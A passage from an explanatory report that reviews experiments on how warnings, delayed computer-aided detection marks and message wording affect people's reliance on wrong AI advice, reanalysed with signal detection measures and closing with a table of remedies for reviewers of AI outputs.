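Other warnings have had a clearer effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong about ten, all with the same mixture of colours. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

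The "20% wrong" group followed fewer of the wrong recommendations than the group without information, although the difference was significant only in the second half of the pictures shown with advice. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either group. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in a third, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone.

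People probably had the ability to reject the wrong recommendations they followed. When the researchers removed the AI, the group without information made significantly fewer mistakes on the same kind of picture. These participants also did not overestimate the AI's accuracy. They put its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates were. They may have followed the AI because their threshold for overruling it was high or because they had stopped looking carefully at some of the pictures.

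The main measure was the share of wrong recommendations that people followed, which is 1 − H. There is no figure for F, so the warning may only have made people less willing to follow any advice. Suppose a participant has a d′ of 2 and a warning raises H from 70% to 80% only by moving the threshold. F then rises from 7% to 12%. With ten wrong recommendations and 50 correct ones, the participant catches one more error but rejects two or three more correct recommendations.

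The contrast with Peters and Scharlau may come from which images the AI got wrong. Vicente and Matute's AI always failed on the same kind of picture, which people could classify fairly well alone. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right only about two-thirds of the time without advice, and the wrong advice was spread at random across the images. A warning can prompt people to use an ability they already have, but it doesn't teach them a new way to recognise errors. How long the warning stays visible may also matter. Peters and Scharlau mention another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance, whereas their own disclaimer appeared only at the start.

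### Warning people about marks on mammograms

Several experiments have studied computer-aided detection, in which software draws a box around a suspicious area of an image. The participants had no medical training, and the researchers inserted the cancers into healthy mammograms, so radiologists may react differently.

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments with 40 people each. When a cancer was present, the software boxed it 60% of the time, boxed the wrong area 20% of the time and drew no box the other 20%. It also drew a box on a quarter of the healthy images.

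In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and half read that an incorrect box was likely to make them miss one. The wording had no detectable effect on d′ or c. The other two experiments used much blunter instructions. One group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them".

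The warning changed people's behaviour. When half the images contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers outside a box and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box. When only 10% contained a cancer, the warned group again raised fewer false alarms on these healthy images, but missed about as many cancers as the other group. A misplaced box still misled people who had read that they should ignore it.

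Kunar and Watson attribute the improvement in the second experiment to higher sensitivity, because d′ rose for images with wrong boxes. But they calculated d′ with the cancer as the signal, and d′ with wrong advice then rises whenever people defer less. A better test uses the box as the output under review and a wrong box as the signal. H is then the share of boxed healthy images that people call clear, and F is the share of correctly boxed cancers that they miss. The warning raised H without detectably changing F, which looks like a real gain in sensitivity to wrong boxes.

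A change in threshold could still produce this result, because F was low to begin with. Suppose a person has a D of 3 and their threshold δ falls from 1.0 to 0.5. H rises from 69% to 84%, while F rises only from 0.6% to 2.3%. With 60 correctly boxed cancers, this adds about one miss per person, which a comparison of two groups of 20 could easily fail to detect.

The experiments also had no group with neutral instructions. Some of the difference may have arisen because one group was told to use the boxes, so the size of the benefit from a warning alone is unknown. The warning did not seem to work by making people search longer, since in the second experiment the warned group averaged 1.6 seconds per image and the other group 1.7.

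### Showing the marks later

Another approach is to let people form an opinion before they see the computer's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested two versions of this with 20 people each. Each person judged 1,000 mammograms with the computer's boxes visible from the start and 1,000 with the boxes available later. Ten percent of the images contained a cancer.

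In the first version, people gave an answer and could then ask to see the boxes, but they asked to see them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of cancers and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy images, compared with 26% and 30% when the boxes appeared automatically. These average rates give a d′ of 1.42 and a c of 0.24 with boxes on request, and a d′ of 1.17 and a c of −0.06 with automatic boxes. People were therefore more willing to report a cancer when the boxes appeared automatically.

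The published analysis reports the opposite for c and no difference in d′. Its statistics are very similar to those from the second version of the experiment. For example, the t values for the difference in c are 3.65 and 3.82 with wrong boxes, and 1.62 and 1.76 with no box. A mix-up between the two sets of data would explain both the reversed result and the similarity, but the published figures can't confirm it. It is safer to rely on the error rates than on this analysis.

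In the second version, the boxes always appeared after the first answer, the order US regulators require. People missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. If the false-alarm rates were equal, d′ would rise by 0.25 and c would fall by 0.13. Kunar reports a lower c but no overall change in d′, and calls the combination "puzzling".

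Most of the improvement came from images where the software had boxed the wrong area. Participants did not have to point to the cancer, so someone who answered "cancer" might have found the real one or might have believed the wrong box. People spent only half a second on the second look on average, and Kunar thinks they were more likely trusting the software than searching again. Some of the additional correct answers may therefore have come from believing the wrong box, and Kunar recommends asking people to click on the cancer in future experiments.

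If the box is treated as the output under review, people seem to do worse when the boxes come later. They missed 11% of correctly boxed cancers with the later boxes, up from 6% with the earlier ones, so F rose. They rejected about the same share of boxes on healthy images, so H barely changed. This implies that delaying the boxes lowered d′ by about 0.33 and c by about 0.16.

The next table gives the published results, with cancer as the signal. A higher c means a stronger tendency to answer "no cancer". The d′ for correct boxes needs some caution, because a correct box can appear only on an image with a cancer, so its false-alarm rate has to come from other images.

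| Change | d′, correct box | d′, wrong box | d′, no box | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild warning instead of mild praise | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Strong warning instead of an instruction to use the boxes, 50% cancers | No clear change | Higher | No clear change | Higher with correct boxes only |
| The same, 10% cancers | Higher | Higher | No clear change | Higher overall |
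| Boxes on request instead of automatic | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Lower with wrong boxes, but contradicted by the error rates |
| Boxes after a first answer instead of automatic | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Lower with wrong boxes |

### Wording the system's verdict

Boxes attract the eye and may distract people from the rest of an image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a message beside the mammogram. In four experiments with a total of 152 people, the message for suspect images was either "Cancer Present" or the more tentative "Cancer Likely". The remaining images had either no message or one that read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

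Each person saw 300 images, of which 30 contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images, so fewer than one in five of its warnings were correct. When it raised no warning, it was correct 95% of the time.

These results are easier to convert than those for the boxes, because both flagged and unflagged images included some with a cancer and some without. Under the contingent criterion model, a person's criteria for flagged and unflagged images differ by 2δ, twice the average approval bias. This gap was wider when the wording was definite rather than tentative, and when every image carried a message, so both choices made people defer more to the software.

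More deference did not always mean worse results. People missed the fewest cancers when the message said "Cancer Present" and appeared only on suspect images, and false alarms did not differ significantly among the four designs. d′ was also higher with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely" (p = 0.03). It seems unlikely that changing one word would make a cancer easier to recognise. Each design was tested in a separate experiment with different participants, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

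The evidence about messages on unflagged images is more useful for reviewers of other systems. People missed more cancers when every image carried a message. Labelling most outputs "no problem found" might similarly discourage people from checking them, and leaving those outputs unlabelled would be easy to test.

### Choosing a remedy

An organisation should check for lapses first. If reviewers do examine the outputs but d′ is low, they need better information or more knowledge. The criterion c needs correcting only if it is far from its best value. Most of the remedies below have at best partial support, so it is worth trying a remedy on a test set with known errors and measuring H and F before and after.

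| Diagnosis | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Low d′ | Choose or train reviewers with more knowledge of the subject | Partial: Benk and Miller found a higher d′ among people who knew more, but did not test training |
| Low d′ | Show how the system reached its output | Partial: people in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues handled correct advice better but caught no more errors |
| Low d′ | Give the decision to another reviewer, or stop reviewing outputs where errors are rare and cheap | Follows from the model only |
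| c too high | Advise reviewers once to be sceptical | Experiments found little or no effect |
| c too high | Warn explicitly and prominently about errors | Experiments by Vicente and Matute and by Kunar and Watson support it, but the cost in needless rejections is uncertain |
| c too high | Show the system's answer only after the reviewer has given one | Mixed: people in the experiment by Kunar missed fewer cancers but dismissed more correct marks |
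| c too high | Label only suspect cases | Patterson and Kunar found less deference and fewer missed cancers |
| c too high | Make rejecting as easy as approving, and tell reviewers what each mistake costs | Follows from the model only |
| c too low | Have a second person settle disagreements without seeing the system's answer | Berger and colleagues' simulation found higher accuracy overall, but fewer of the AI's errors caught |
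| Lapses | Shorten queues, or send reviewers only the outputs most likely to be wrong | Follows from the model only |
| Lapses | Plant obvious errors and tell reviewers which ones they missed | Airport security uses a similar scheme, but its effect on lapses in reviewing AI outputs is untested |
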